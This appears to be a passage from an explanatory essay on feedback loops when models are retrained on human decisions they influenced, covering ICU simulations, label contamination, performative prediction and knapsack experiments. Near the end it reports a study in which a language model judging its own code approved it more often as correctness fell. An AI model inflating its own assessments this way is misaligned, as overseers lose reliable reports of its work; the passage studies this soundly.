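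*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) uses a simulation to show how retraining can make a model worse. Models that predicted deaths in intensive care were repeatedly retrained. When a model wrongly predicted a death and the simulated clinician trusted it, the patient was recorded as dead in the data used for retraining. In the basic version, all other records were correct, but the model's false alarms still kept increasing because it also learned to predict death for patients who resembled the wrongly recorded ones. If the model had reproduced the records perfectly, it could not have become worse, because the records were never less accurate than its predictions.

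The increase was slower when clinicians trusted the model less. But this simulation could err in only one direction, because Adam and colleagues assumed that missed deaths never changed the records.

### Why the firm cannot see which way it is going

A firm that scores its model against people's decisions cannot tell whether joint utility is rising or falling. If each new model perfectly imitates the decisions it learned from, it gets a perfect score either way.

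Records of how often people overrule the model do not show whether overruling it improved accuracy. Suppose that a model is right on 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases and that doctors overrule it 100 times. Joint accuracy is 90% if the doctors are right every time they overrule it and 70% if they are wrong every time. The hospital's records show 100 overruled recommendations in both cases, but the next model, retrained on the joint decisions, will be much better in the first case and much worse in the second.

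Scoring a model against decisions it has influenced can also make it look far better than it is. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked people to label the themes in 200 quotes from conversations about health and vaccines. They scored GPT-4's labels using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses labels or adds wrong ones. The labels scored 0.47 against the majority view of people who worked alone and 0.79 against the majority view of people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. GPT-4's labels were identical in both comparisons, so the higher score does not reflect a better model. The task was subjective, so the lower score does not measure accuracy against the truth.

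To find out whether it is improving or getting worse, a firm needs a sample of cases with independently verified answers. In the example with 1,000 cases, checking 50 of the 100 overruled recommendations would be more than enough. Only overruled cases affect δ, because when a doctor keeps a recommendation, the doctor and the model are either both right or both wrong. Measuring joint accuracy, c and w requires a random sample of all cases, because the mistakes that doctors and the model share occur in cases where they agree. The specialists who verify the answers should not see the model's advice, and the firm should repeat the check after each retraining.

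Sühr and colleagues recommend following up with patients or having outside experts confirm diagnoses. At a minimum, they say, firms should train only on decisions that are likely to be right. Selecting decisions on which the doctor and the model agreed would leave their shared errors in the training data.

Following patients up can mislead too, because treatment changes their outcomes. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that predicts a dangerous fall in blood pressure. If doctors prevent the fall with treatment, the prediction will look like a false alarm.

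### How this differs from performative prediction

A prediction is called *performative* if it changes the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects a customer to default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Its theory, which Sühr and colleagues build on, describes the data as a function of the model in use.

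A model is *performatively stable* if it has the lowest average error on the data that its own use produces, so that retraining on that data would return the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower average error when each model is evaluated on the data that its own use produces. A performatively stable model may not be performatively optimal.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. In a version with invented numbers, the chance of heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 75% is stable because it makes the chance 75%. But a forecast of about 83% has a lower average squared error. Although that forecast is too high, it raises the chance to about 77%, which makes the outcome easier to predict.

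In the framework of Sühr and colleagues, the model affects the diagnosis a doctor records but not the disease the patient has. A stable model can therefore match every record and still be wrong about many patients. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data collected there never contradict the model.

Perdomo and colleagues also prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if small changes to the model have a small enough effect on the data, given certain conditions on how the firm measures error. In *Formalizing questions about feedback loops from model predictions*, Jessica Hullman doubts that the effect is always this small when people oversee a model. A small update that contradicts their expectations might make them stop trusting the model altogether, which would change their decisions a great deal.

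### What the knapsack data suggest

Because people improved on the weaker knapsack models and δ was close to zero for the best one, Sühr and colleagues conclude that retraining would probably settle at a stable point near 92% of the best possible value. On their curve, this would happen quickly, because people with the weakest model scored 89.4%, and people with models that scored about 89.4% reached roughly 92% or 93%.

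The evidence for this stable point is weak. Given the margin of error, the best model's δ could be anywhere from about −0.8 to +1.8 points, and nobody tested a better model, so the curve might stay above the line for longer. With right-or-wrong scoring, δ was positive for all six models, so there was no stable point in the range tested.

After the experiment, the researchers trained models on participants' packings. The models' quality ranged from below 72% to above 92%. People's own packings averaged about 90%, so a model trained to imitate people could do much worse than they did, or better. The researchers did not give these models to people, because that would have required several experiments in sequence. It is therefore unknown how people would have responded to them.

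### Experiments with real retraining

There seems to be no published experiment in which researchers repeatedly retrained a model on the joint decisions and had people use each new version. Glickman and Sharot came close, but they trained their network on the answers of people who had worked alone and did not retrain it after others had used it.

Other researchers have repeatedly retrained models without people in the loop. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) describes classifiers retrained on a mix of new human labels and the classifiers' own labels. Accuracy improved as the data grew, but bias increased.

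In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) repeatedly trained language models on programs the models had written. Some versions of the experiment kept only programs that passed fixed automatic checks, such as whether they compiled. In others, the model judged its own programs, and one version had no review. Every version produced a model worse than the original, although the fixed checks sometimes slowed the decline. In the clearest failure, the model approved its own programs more often as they became less correct.

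These results suggest that a reviewer whose standards change with the model offers little protection. Doctors could become such reviewers if their judgement moves towards the model's, as it did for the people who judged faces. However, the results do not imply that retraining on joint decisions must fail, because a doctor can replace a wrong answer with a right one, while these checks could only accept or reject a program.
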